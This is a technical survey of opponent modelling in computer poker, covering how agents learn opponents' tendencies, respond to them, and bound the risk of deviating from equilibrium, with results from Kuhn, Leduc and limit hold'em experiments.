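Large mistakes take far fewer spots to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap. Someone who never bluffs bets only 50% of the time, so by the same calculation 12 spots are enough. The best response also gains twice as much against this player as against the one with five bluffs.

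An opponent's tendencies are harder to learn when the opponent changes strategy. The agent can discard old hands, but if it keeps only the last 48 spots, it can never measure the betting frequency to better than about 12.5 percentage points either way.

### Counting actions

The oldest approach is to keep statistics on an opponent. The University of Alberta's poker group did this in Loki and Poki, two programs from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Murgoci and colleagues describe early work of this kind as feeding hand-picked statistics into expert rules or a simple neural network.

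Schauenberg (2006), in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, tested a program that counts how often the opponent takes each action in each situation and which hands they show at each showdown. If the opponent has folded five times, called three times and raised twice in a situation, the program predicts a fold 50% of the time, a call 30% and a raise 20%. It then searches for the action with the highest average result.

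These counts require no guesses about cards the program never saw, but together they can describe a player who could not exist. Suppose the program has bet a few jacks in Kuhn poker, and the opponent has called every time and shown a king. The program then predicts that the opponent will always call and always have a king. But when the program holds the jack, the opponent has a queen half the time, and will eventually fold or show one. Vexbot's error was of this kind.

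Schauenberg ran the program in Leduc hold'em in runs of four million hands. It took about 200,000 hands to settle on a best response to an opponent who always calls, and 1,825,000 against one who always raises. Against an equilibrium player, it was still short of a best response after four million hands, though by less than 0.001 chips a hand. The program's default assumptions had produced a best response to the first two opponents before any hands were played. But it replaced each default after a single observation, played worse as a result, and needed those hands to recover.

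A program can profit long before its model of an opponent is accurate. Schauenberg's program for limit hold'em pools showdowns from similar hands, starting with those in which both players bet exactly as they have in the current hand. If there are too few, it adds hands in which each player made the same number of bets and raises over the first two rounds combined, and the same number on the turn and on the river. It then loosens the criteria in steps, until it accepts any hand in which the opponent made the same total number of bets and raises. In three matches of 40,000 hands against Poki, the program won 776, 868 and 585 mbb/hand, and Schauenberg estimates that it began to win after about 500 hands. Poki was a weak opponent because its developers had designed it for tables with many players, and in two of the matches it would have lost less by folding every hand.

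### A prior over whole strategies

Southey and colleagues use Bayes' rule to do more with each hand. They begin with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using, and update it as play goes on. Write $h$ for the opponent's private cards and $a_1,a_2,\dots$ for their actions in a hand. After a showdown the agent knows $h$. After a fold it adds up the probabilities for every hand $h'$ the opponent could have held. If $O$ stands for everything the agent has seen, then

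$$P(\sigma\mid O)\propto P(\sigma)\prod_{\text{showdowns}}\prod_i\sigma(a_i\mid h)\prod_{\text{folds}}\sum_{h'}\prod_i\sigma(a_i\mid h').$$

The probability of each action also depends on the shared cards and the earlier betting, which the formula omits for brevity. The agent's own strategy cancels out.

In a Kuhn poker example, the agent is in the second seat with a queen. It assumes that its opponent bets every king and either no jacks or a third of them. The table shows how each event changes the odds between the two strategies.

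| What the agent sees | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| The opponent bets and the agent folds | 4 to 3 in favour of the bluffer |
| The opponent checks and shows a jack | 3 to 2 in favour of the honest player |
| The agent calls a bet and sees a king | None |
| The agent calls a bet and sees a jack | Rules out the honest player |

A folded hand is weak evidence, but the agent can still use it. One showdown with a jack settles the question.

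The prior for Leduc treats every information set separately, as if the agent had already seen the opponent fold twice, call twice and raise twice at each one. That would be useless in Texas hold'em, where the agent hardly ever returns to the same information set. An expert therefore described each possible Texas hold'em opponent with 10 numbers, including how strong a hand must be before the player bets or raises, and how often the player bluffs and folds compared with an equilibrium. Evidence of bluffing in one situation then changes the agent's predictions in many others.

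Computing the full posterior is too slow for anything but small games with few observations. Southey and colleagues instead drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and updated the probabilities of those alone. They tried three ways of responding:

- The Bayesian best response wins the most on average against all the sampled strategies, weighted by their probabilities.
- The "max a posteriori" (MAP) response is a best response to the single most probable one.
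- Thompson's response draws one sampled strategy at random, using the same probabilities, and plays a best response to it. The agent therefore goes on trying different replies while it is still unsure.

In 200-hand Leduc matches, the MAP and Thompson's responses reached a steady win rate within about 10 hands, and the Bayesian best response took longer. All three won about the same amount overall, clearly more than Vexbot did. These agents needed far fewer hands than Schauenberg's program because picking one of 1,000 candidates takes far less evidence than estimating hundreds of separate probabilities. But Southey and colleagues drew the opponents from the same prior that the agents used, which they call the best possible case for their method. In Texas hold'em, Thompson's response did only about as well as Vexbot over 200 hands, with a small advantage late in the match.

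### Why more hands may not correct the model

When the same agents played an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, they assigned nearly all the probability to one sampled strategy in fewer than 20 hands, even though the equilibrium was not among the 1,000 samples.

*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) calls a method consistent if its model approaches a static opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows without limit. It proves that the sampled Bayesian best response is not consistent, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but none of the sampled strategies plays it more than 50%. The model is a weighted average of the samples, so it can never give rock a probability above 50%, however many hands are played.

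Better samples do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the opponent chooses each option a third of the time, and the samples are as follows.

| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three samples is exactly the opponent's strategy, but Bayes' rule weights each sample by how well it alone explains the record. Every three rounds, the opponent plays each option once on average, which multiplies each sample's probability by the product in the last column. Sample A gains on C by a factor of 0.032/0.030 each time. After 300 rounds, the odds favour A over C by more than 600 to 1, and further play increases the error.

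Ganzfried's remedy is to search all possible strategies instead of a sample. His method describes the opponent by the probability $y_i$ of each whole sequence of actions with given cards, and maximises

$$\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)\log y_i+\sum_t\log\sum_{j\in O_t}q_j\,y_j.$$

The first term is the prior, with $\alpha_i=2$ in the experiments. In the second term, $O_t$ contains every sequence consistent with what the agent saw in hand $t$, which is one sequence after a showdown and several after a fold. The factor $q_j$ weights each sequence by the probability of its deal. If every $\alpha_i$ is at least 1, the function is concave, so any local maximum is global and hill climbing will reach the most probable strategy.

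The proof of consistency needs three conditions. The prior must allow for the true strategy, different strategies must produce different observations, and play must keep returning to every situation the agent wants to learn about. Exploitation can break the last condition. For example, an agent that stops betting learns nothing more about how the opponent responds to a bet.

Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents, playing 3,000 hands against each. The agent always sat in the first seat. The older methods used 10 sampled strategies.

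| Method | Chips per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best equilibrium for each opponent | 0.173 |
| MAP response | 0.537 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| True best response | 0.576 |

The new method overtook the others within the first hundred hands and finished with 99% of the possible exploitation gain. The inconsistent methods still achieved 90% to 95%, because an agent can find the right reply in a game this small without an accurate model. Larger games may be harder, since the number of samples needed for good results may grow exponentially.

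All the modelling methods also beat the best equilibrium from the first hand, before they had learned anything about the individual opponent. Ganzfried drew the opponents from a prior centred on choosing every action equally often, and the agents started with that prior. Part of their advantage therefore came from information about the opponents as a group.

### When to start exploiting

An agent that explores for too long wastes hands it could have used to win chips. Hoehn and colleagues studied this trade-off in Kuhn poker with an agent in the first seat and a static opponent who avoids dominated actions. Such an opponent's strategy is fully described by how often they bluff with a jack after a check and how often they call a bet with a queen. The possible pairs of frequencies fall into six regions, each with its own best response, so the agent only has to find the opponent's region.

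Even so, the agent needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum win rate against a typical opponent, and several hundred against most of the others. A second agent skipped the estimation and compared how much six fixed strategies and an equilibrium strategy won. It had not reached the maximum win rate after 900 hands.

The problem is much easier if the agent settles for less than the maximum. Hoehn and colleagues had the agent explore for a set number of hands, then play a best response to its estimate of the opponent's strategy for the rest of the match. Switching after 50 hands was a good choice against every opponent, in matches of 100, 200 and 400 hands. A weak prior, worth two imaginary observations, did better than one worth 20 because real observations could outweigh it sooner.

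The agent can also explore without giving up its guarantee. Player 1 has many equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker, and those that bet the king more than 70% of the time (α above about 0.23) led to better results than the rest. With α = 0, player 1 never bets first, so it never finds out how often player 2 calls with a queen. Hoehn and colleagues also tried a strategy that forces as many showdowns as possible, however much it loses. Against each opponent, the best learner used either this strategy or an equilibrium that bets often.

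### Starting from an equilibrium

An agent in full-sized poker cannot explore everything, so it needs a sensible guess for the situations it has not seen. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, take that guess from an equilibrium. Their program counts the opponent's actions after each sequence of public events, and adds five imaginary observations of an equilibrium player. If the equilibrium takes action $a$ with probability $p^*_a$ and the opponent has taken it $c_a$ times out of $n$, the estimate is

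$$\frac{5p^*_a+c_a}{5+n}.$$

In the river hand, $p^*=0.75$ for a bet. If the opponent checks the first two times, their raw betting frequency is zero, while the formula gives 54%. After 30 bets in 48 spots, the formula gives 64%, close to the observed 62.5%.

The program then turns a frequency into a range by assuming that the opponent departs from the equilibrium as little as the counts allow. If an equilibrium player raises half the time and the opponent raises 30% of the time, the program removes the weakest hands from the raising range until it contains 30% of all hands. In the river hand, it would conclude that someone who bets too rarely has cut back on bluffs. That is correct for the player with five bluffs but wrong for the player who checks five winners, and showdowns would not correct the error because the program does not use the opponent's revealed cards.

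Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the program in limit hold'em. It played a fixed equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match, then updated its model and its best response every 50 hands. Three of the opponents (GUS2, Dr. Sahbak and Tommybot) were chosen because they had done worst in computer poker competitions. The table gives win rates in mbb/hand.

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy throughout | Modelling after 1,000 hands |
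|---|---|---|
| Random | 854 | 1,769 |
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Always folds | 646 | 719 |
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Always calls | 582 | 930 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

Modelling raised the program's win rate against all seven opponents. The figures understate the effect, because the program played the equilibrium strategy for the first third of every match before switching. Its result against Tommybot implies that it won about 1,300 mbb/hand after the switch.

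Against GUS2 and the player who always raises, however, the program's win rate fell for several hundred hands after the switch before it recovered. Ganzfried and Sandholm traced the drop to parts of the game that the equilibrium strategy rarely enters, where the program had learned little about its opponent from a thousand hands of equilibrium play. In the 1,006th hand against the player who always raises, for example, the program reached the river with nothing better than a ten. It had correctly learned that this opponent could hold almost anything. But it had rarely seen the opponent face a raise on the river, so it assumed the opponent would fold weak hands, as the equilibrium strategy does. It bluffed with a raise, and the opponent raised again.

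### Choosing among prepared responses

*Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that prepares a set of counter-strategies before the match and learns only which of them wins most, without estimating the opponent's strategy. With four counter-strategies, it has four averages to estimate, one for the winnings of each, however complicated the game is.

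Bard and colleagues built the counter-strategies from records of 13 programs in a 2010 competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each program and all the cards visible. Each counter-strategy is a cautious reply called a restricted response, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines with a schedule based on confidence. The calculation that produced each counter-strategy also produced an imitation of the program. Bard and colleagues used these imitations to choose a small set of counter-strategies, at each step adding the one that improved the set most.

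During a match, the program plays a weighted mixture of its counter-strategies and shifts weight towards those with the best estimated results. After each hand, it estimates how every counter-strategy would have done across all the private cards the program might have held. A single hand therefore provides evidence about every counter-strategy, and much of the luck cancels out. For the estimates to be unbiased, the mixture must sometimes take every action that any counter-strategy would take, so each one keeps a weight of at least 2%.

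Bard and colleagues ran 3,000-hand matches of limit hold'em against the imitations. The agents they tested included a fixed strategy built as a response to the pooled records of the four programs behind the small set. The table gives average winnings in mbb/hand.

| Strategy | Against those four imitations | Against all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 369 | 174 |
| Fixed response to the pooled records | 683 | 275 |
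| Adaptive, large set | 660 | 290 |
| Adaptive, four counter-strategies | 733 | 293 |

The four counter-strategies did at least as well as the large set because each extra strategy takes more hands to evaluate. The fixed response, which does not adapt during a match, still achieved about 85% of the adaptive program's gain over equilibrium in both tests. Most of the gain therefore came from records of how such programs usually play, and only about 15% came from observing the current opponent.

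The imitations came from the same records as the counter-strategies, but the approach also worked against unfamiliar programs. With four counter-strategies, it would have won the total-winnings event at the 2011 competition, earning 317 mbb/hand to the runner-up's 277.

### Networks that learn to adapt

Recent agents learn to adapt by playing many different opponents in training. Murgoci and colleagues' agent, AlphaExploitem, uses a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence and learns which parts of it matter. One part of the transformer turns each finished hand into a short list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a description of the session so far. The network receives the raw actions and revealed cards, so nobody has to decide in advance which statistics to keep.

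AlphaExploitem trains in 100-hand sessions against three pools of opponents. The first is a league of its own strongest past versions, which teaches it to play soundly. The second contains the scripted weak players. The third contains a wider range of its past versions, whose flaws nobody designed. These versions also use their records of earlier hands, so they can adapt to AlphaExploitem while it adapts to them.

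Murgoci and colleagues measured how much the record of past hands contributes by hiding it from the trained agent and changing nothing else. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the one-chip ante.

| Game and scripted opponents | With past hands | Past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
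| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, hiding the past hands cut the agent's winnings by about half. The agent did as well against new opponents as against familiar ones, so it had learned to recognise types of play rather than just memorising the training pool. Murgoci and colleagues consider the drop in winnings a lower bound on the value of the history, because they find that the agent without it still wins more than an equilibrium strategy. That holds against the training opponents (0.54 versus 0.41 for the equilibrium strategy) but not against the new ones (0.52 versus 0.53).

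The difference could also be too large, because the network never had to play well without this input during training. However, a separate agent that trained only in the league, with no access to past hands, won about 0.5 against the training opponents in Leduc, which suggests that any overestimate is small.

Most of the gain over equilibrium here came from watching the opponent, unlike in the tests by Bard and colleagues. One likely reason is that the scripted players differ so much that no single reply suits them all. They are also crude, and all are static except a Kuhn player that switches between the maniac's strategy and the folder's every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the agent copes with changing opponents in general.

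Less extreme opponents are harder to exploit. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer for Leduc poker that combines learning with simple counts of the opponent's actions. At every decision, it receives the opponent's folding, calling and raising frequencies in five contexts: overall, in each of the two betting rounds, when facing a raise and when not. It first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, except that 15% of its actions are random so that it sees how opponents respond to unusual play. It then learns to move towards a best response, but training keeps it closer to the equilibrium against less exploitable opponents.

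The 12 test opponents represent six styles, such as players who call or fold too much, each in a mild and a strong form. Caen and colleagues made them by changing an equilibrium strategy only where it mixes actions. These opponents' actions therefore lose nothing against the equilibrium, which should only break even against them. In the tests, its average result was almost exactly zero. An agent can beat these opponents only by exploiting the fact that they mix actions in the wrong proportions.

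Against 12 opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. Most of that gain came from one opponent, the strong maniac, against which it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other 11 was 0.041. A best response to each opponent would have gained about 0.46 on average, so StratFormer achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain. It lost 0.050 a hand against the equilibrium strategy.

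The agent's worst result was against the mild version of the player who calls too much, where it did 0.171 big blinds a hand worse than the equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too often against a player who rarely folds. The agent received that player's folding frequency as an input at every decision, so the problem was probably more in how the network had learned to use the frequency than in the frequency itself.

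## What does exploiting an opponent risk, and can the risk be bounded?

An agent that leaves the equilibrium to exploit an opponent gives up its guarantee. In the river hand, a caller who always folds averages 37.5 chips against a bettor who bluffs with five losing hands, but zero if the bettor switches to bluffing with all 20 losing hands. The equilibrium caller averages 25 in both cases. Compared with equilibrium play, always folding therefore gains 12.5 chips when the read is right and loses 25 when the bettor has switched, so the read has to be right more than two thirds of the time for always folding to average more.

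A smaller deviation reduces the gain and the risk together. A caller who calls with probability $c$ below one half gains $25(\frac12-c)$ chips over equilibrium play when $k=5$ and loses $50(\frac12-c)$ when $k=20$, so the risk in this hand is always twice the gain. For example, calling a quarter of the time gains 6.25 chips and risks 12.5.

### Wrong models and opponents who change

Sometimes the model is wrong from the start. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much a player can lose by relying on a wrong model in heads-up limit hold'em. They modelled seven programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified game. The response to one program, A60, won 2,170 mbb/hand against it, while an equilibrium strategy won only 93. But the same response lost between 305 and 701 mbb/hand to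 each of the other six programs and to the equilibrium strategy. Even A60, a very weak player, beat all six responses designed for the other programs.

Even a small error in the opponent model reduces winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same equilibrium computation and differ only in how long it ran. Against S1239, the response to S1239 won 106 mbb/hand, while the response to S1399 won 75.

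A correct model can also go out of date, because opponents react. In *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?*, the poker player Phil Galfond warns that an opponent who notices an adjustment can counter it, leaving the player who adjusted first worse off. He advises exploiting weaker players ruthlessly and staying hard to exploit against stronger ones.

An opponent can even set a trap by bluffing too rarely at first. This loses nothing to the equilibrium caller, so the bettor can bluff with only five hands while the caller collects data. Once the caller starts folding to every bet, the bettor bluffs with everything and wins an extra 25 chips each time. An alert caller might notice fairly soon, since a bettor who bluffs with five hands would bet eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. Eight bad folds would still cost 200 chips on average, as much as 16 good folds gain.

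### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. It treats doubt about the model as part of the game:

1. Take a model of the opponent, $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$, and choose a weight $p$ between 0 and 1.
2. Add a hidden random event at the start of each hand. With probability $p$, the imaginary opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise, this opponent may play any strategy.
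3. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game with CFR or a similar method, and play the agent's side of it in the real game.

With $p=0$ the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

In the river hand with a model of $k=5$, if the caller always folds, the free bettor bluffs with all 20 losers, so the average number of bluffs is $5p+20(1-p)=20-15p$. Folding is the best reply only if this average is below 10, which requires $p$ to be above 2/3, the same value as the break-even point for the read. At any lower $p$, the free bettor can bring the average up to exactly 10, and the caller goes back to calling half the time.

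A full game contains many decisions with different break-even points. As $p$ rises, the solution first includes the deviations that gain a lot for little risk and adds the riskiest ones last. Johanson and colleagues plotted gain against exploitability for a range of weights and found that giving up a little of the gain removed most of the exploitability.

They also proved that no strategy makes a better trade against the model. Let $\sigma_1$ be a restricted response with exploitability $\epsilon$. The free opponent plays a best response to it, so the agent averages

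$$p\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)(v-\epsilon)$$

in the modified game. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most $\epsilon$ would win at least $v-\epsilon$ from the same free opponent. If it also won more from the model, it would beat $\sigma_1$ in the modified game, which is impossible because $\sigma_1$ is a best response there.

For the same seven programs, Johanson and colleagues chose weights that made each restricted response exploitable for about 100 mbb/hand in the simplified game. The table compares these restricted responses with the best responses, in mbb/hand. The "wrong opponent" columns show each response's average result against the other six programs and the equilibrium strategy.

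| Program modelled | Equilibrium | Restricted, right opponent | Best response, right opponent | Restricted, wrong opponent | Best response, wrong opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 7 | −472 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 11 | −318 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 32 | −63 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 37 | −167 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | 50 | −30 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 | 52 | −11 |
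| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | 57 | −2 |

Against the opponents they were built to exploit, the restricted responses kept about a quarter of the exploitation gain from the two weakest programs and most of it from the three strongest. Against other opponents they still won on average, but usually less than the 46 to 62 mbb/hand that equilibrium play won from the same opponents. Their worst single result was a loss of 45 mbb/hand.

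Johanson and colleagues then built an adaptive program that chose among four prepared responses during 1,000-hand matches. Against two programs that had not been used to prepare it, it won more than an equilibrium strategy did when its responses were restricted, but did poorly when they were best responses.

### When the data are thin

Using the single weight $p$ means treating the model as equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that restricted responses can fail for this reason. They tested against an aggressive program close to equilibrium, similar to an earlier one called Orange. Even a perfect response in the simplified game could win only 28 mbb/hand from it.

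With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the restricted responses more exploitable and reduced their winnings against Orange. Wherever the model had no data, it treated Orange as always calling, so the responses were tuned to calls that Orange might never make. A million hands of Orange playing against itself did not help either, because they never reached many situations that another opponent could create.

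A data biased response replaces $p$ with a separate weight $P(I)$ at each information set $I$. The imaginary opponent's strategy there is

$$\sigma_2(I,a)=P(I)\,\sigma_{\text{fix}}(I,a)+(1-P(I))\,\sigma_2'(I,a),$$

where $\sigma_2'$ is free. If the agent has never seen the opponent act at $I$, the weight is zero and the agent prepares for the worst. One version raises the weight in a straight line from zero to a chosen maximum at 10 observations. Another uses $n/(s+n)$ after $n$ observations, times the maximum. With $s=1$ and a maximum of 1, one observation gives a weight of 1/2 and nine give 9/10.

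The formula $n/(s+n)$ also has a Bayesian meaning. Suppose the agent is unsure which prior to use, but considers any worth at most $s$ imaginary observations at each information set. Johanson and Bowling proved that the data biased response maximizes the agent's worst-case winnings across those priors.

In the tests, the straight-line version worked with any amount of data. With a hundred or a thousand observed hands, the strategy gained very little, but it also became only slightly more exploitable, provided the maximum weight was below 1. This version also made records of Orange playing itself useful. A version that gave full weight after a single observation still did badly, so the assumption that Orange would call was not the only problem with restricted responses.

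Both methods still need someone to choose a weight, and the same weight can be harmless against one opponent and dangerous against another.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent can also limit its risk by tracking how much it has gained from its opponent's mistakes and risking no more than that. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no agent could exploit an opponent beyond equilibrium play without risking the game value, but they disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015). Jeary and Turrini describe the result and its algorithms. An older method by McCracken and Bowling also adjusted its risk to past results, but its guarantee held only for an infinitely long match.

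The idea depends on gifts, the opponent strategies that lose chips to at least one equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps an allowance, which starts at zero. After each hand, the allowance changes by

$$u_1(\sigma_1,\tau)-v,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strategy the agent has just used and $\tau$ is the most damaging opponent strategy consistent with the cards and actions the agent saw. The agent never uses a strategy whose exploitability is greater than its allowance, so the allowance cannot fall below zero. Over the whole match, the agent therefore averages at least the game value, even if the opponent was setting a trap.

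A program can't safely use its actual winnings as its allowance for risk, because they may be luck. For example, a program might play the first round of rock-paper-scissors at random and then, only if it won, throw paper. An opponent who knows this throws scissors in the second round. The program averages zero in the first round, but a third of the time it wins that round and then loses the second, so it loses a third of a point on average.

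The allowance grows slowly in the river hand. Suppose the caller is playing the equilibrium and sees the bettor check a winner, a mistake worth 50 chips. The caller has learned about only one of the bettor's 40 combinations and must assume perfect play with the other 39, so the allowance rises by $50/40=1.25$ chips. In the next hand, the caller can call 47.5% of the time instead of 50%, which gains 0.625 chips against a bettor with five bluffs. If the bettor then bets a winner, as a best response would, the allowance returns to zero.

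Safe exploitation is possible only if some equilibrium strategy profits from the opponent's play, which rules out many beatable opponents. A bettor whose only fault is bluffing too rarely, for example, never adds to the allowance. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play never profits from an opponent's mistakes, so no deviation from it is safe. Equilibrium play doesn't profit from the nit's mistakes in Kuhn poker either, so a safe player can't win any of the 0.25 chips a hand that exploiting the nit would earn.

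Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms spend the allowance differently:

- "Risk what you've won in expectation" picks, for every hand, the strategy that wins most from the opponent model among those the allowance covers.
- "Best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible" waits until the allowance covers a full best response for one hand.
- "Best equilibrium followed by full exploitation" waits until the allowance covers a best response in every remaining hand, then exploits until the end.

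Jeary and Turrini tested close variants of all three in Kuhn poker with four bet sizes. The agent sat in the first seat, where the game value is −0.0556 chips a hand, and played 1,000 hands in each match. One opponent acted at random for 100 hands and then played a best response to the agent for the other 900. The table gives chips per hand for an agent that starts from an almost exact equilibrium.

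| Opponent | Equilibrium | Exploit at the end | Full exploitation when possible | Risk what is won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2389 | 0.3206 | 0.4453 | 0.5826 |
| Close to equilibrium | −0.0269 | −0.0265 | −0.0175 | −0.0097 |
| Random, then best response | −0.0176 | −0.0287 | −0.0071 | 0.0024 |
| Equilibrium | −0.0556 | −0.0556 | −0.0551 | −0.0556 |

The agent that risked its allowance in every hand more than doubled the equilibrium strategy's winnings from the random player, and also came out ahead against the player who changed. The agent that saved its exploitation for the end did worse than equilibrium play against that player, who had stopped making mistakes by then, but it still stayed above the game value. "Safe" here means winning at least the game value, which can be less than equilibrium play would have won.

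Jeary and Turrini designed their variants for agents that have only an approximate equilibrium. They replace the game value with the worst-case result of the agent's starting strategy, so the agent earns allowance whenever the opponent fails to exploit its flaws. Oddly, this means an agent can win more by starting from a worse strategy. In a version of Kuhn poker with six cards, an agent that started from a crude three-card strategy won 0.481 chips a hand from the random player, while one that started from an almost exact equilibrium won 0.270. The crude strategy could take more risk because its guarantee was weaker. It limited losses to 0.098 chips a hand, compared with 0.061 for the near-equilibrium strategy.

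### Measuring the risk before playing

An agent that accepts a small loss can exploit an opponent without waiting for gifts. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Boning Li and Longbo Huang set a budget for how much any opponent could win beyond the game value. Their agent measures the exploitability of each new strategy before using it and rejects any strategy over the budget.

To detect departures from equilibrium, the agent sorts the opponent's decisions in Leduc into 12 groups by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise. When the opponent's cards stay hidden, it divides each observation among the possible hands. It then compares the frequency of each action in each group with the equilibrium frequency, for a total of 30 comparisons.

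Checking after every hand would normally produce false alarms eventually. To limit them, the agent uses confidence sequences, which are error ranges wide enough to stay valid throughout the match. Under the method's assumptions about how the observations arise, the chance of even one false alarm against a static opponent is at most 5%. The agent acts only when the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.

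This makes it slow to act. By Li and Huang's formula, the range extends about 23 points either side after 100 observations, so the observed frequency has to be about 33 points from equilibrium before it acts. After 1,000 observations, 17 points is enough. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations for each group.

The opponent model starts as an equilibrium player and changes the frequencies of only the actions that passed the test, by the smallest amount the data allow. If an equilibrium player raises 30% of the time and the range for this opponent is 45% to 75%, the model's raising frequency increases to 45%. The agent then computes a data biased response, trying different weights between 0 and 0.9.

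The agent certifies each candidate by searching the complete game for the best response to it. This gives the candidate's exact exploitability, apart from a small error in the game's reference value. If its exploitability is within the budget, the agent plays the candidate unchanged. At each of six checkpoints in an 800-hand match, the agent repeats the calculation with the latest model, lowers the weight if necessary and tries at most two higher weights.

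The check does not use the opponent model, so a wrong model can make the agent win less but cannot push its expected loss over the budget. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own play every hand. The budget in the main Leduc test was 0.15 chips a hand. If the ante counts as a big blind, that is 150 mbb/hand, three times what a professional aims to win.

Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents. Twelve played an equilibrium except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other 12 deviated a little at every decision. The table gives the average exploitation gain in chips per hand over the last fifth of each 800-hand match.

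| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Data biased response, fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium, tests a suspected weakness in 10% of hands and switches to a full best response once those tests have made a convincing profit. Often it never switched, and the cost of testing made it lose overall against three opponents.

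The coin-toss agent used the same detection method as the confidence-scheduled agent and gained slightly more, but its most exploitable strategy was almost 14 times over the budget. A best response is an extreme strategy even when the model is near equilibrium, because wherever the model makes one action slightly better than another, it always plays the better one. Playing the best response half the time keeps half the risk, whereas a restricted response avoids most of it. In a separate calculation with a perfect model of a player who calls too often, a restricted response with a weight of 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

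The confidence-scheduled agent won 18% of the maximum, only 0.016 chips a hand more than a fixed weight of 0.5. Most of its gain therefore comes from the older idea of a restricted response. The new part is that the agent enforces the limit on exploitability, whereas the fixed weight of 0.5 happened to stay under it. On a sample of six opponents, a fixed weight of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

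With the fixed weight, the agent won 0.370 chips a hand from players who made isolated blunders and 0.017 from those who deviated slightly everywhere.

### Traps and longer matches

Li and Huang also tried to trap the agent in Leduc. One opponent computed a new best response whenever the agent changed strategy. The agent's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.0633 chips, which exactly matched the exploitability it had calculated. Without a budget, the same system lost 1.79 chips a hand. Another opponent showed an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

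The agent stayed within its calculated limit, with a tolerance of 0.005 chips, in all 36,000 audited hands across Leduc, a larger Leduc with five ranks and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The proof implies this result, so the audits mainly test the code. The losses without a budget are a better measure of how much protection the check provides.

Longer matches give the agent more evidence about its opponent. A version with narrower error ranges for large samples and a margin of 5 points acted against one of the 12 slightly deviating Leduc players in 800-hand matches, five in 2,400-hand matches and seven in 5,000-hand matches. In the 5,000-hand matches, it lost about 0.002 chips a hand to two of the seven, because detecting a deviation does not guarantee that the response will be profitable.

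In five-rank Leduc, which has 780 information sets instead of 288, the agent acted against none, one and four of the 12 players at the same three match lengths. After 5,000 hands it had gained an average of 0.007 chips a hand, while a best response would have gained 0.38. The agent can also miss large mistakes that rarely come up. Three other five-rank players made mistakes worth 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand, but the agent won nothing extra from them in 800 hands because it saw too few of the relevant situations.

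### Carrying the bounds to larger games

The exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, where computing a candidate takes 6.6 seconds. However, it only works in games small enough to search completely, which rules out full-sized hold'em. The local best response test used on DeepStack cannot replace the check, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability and a certificate requires an upper bound.

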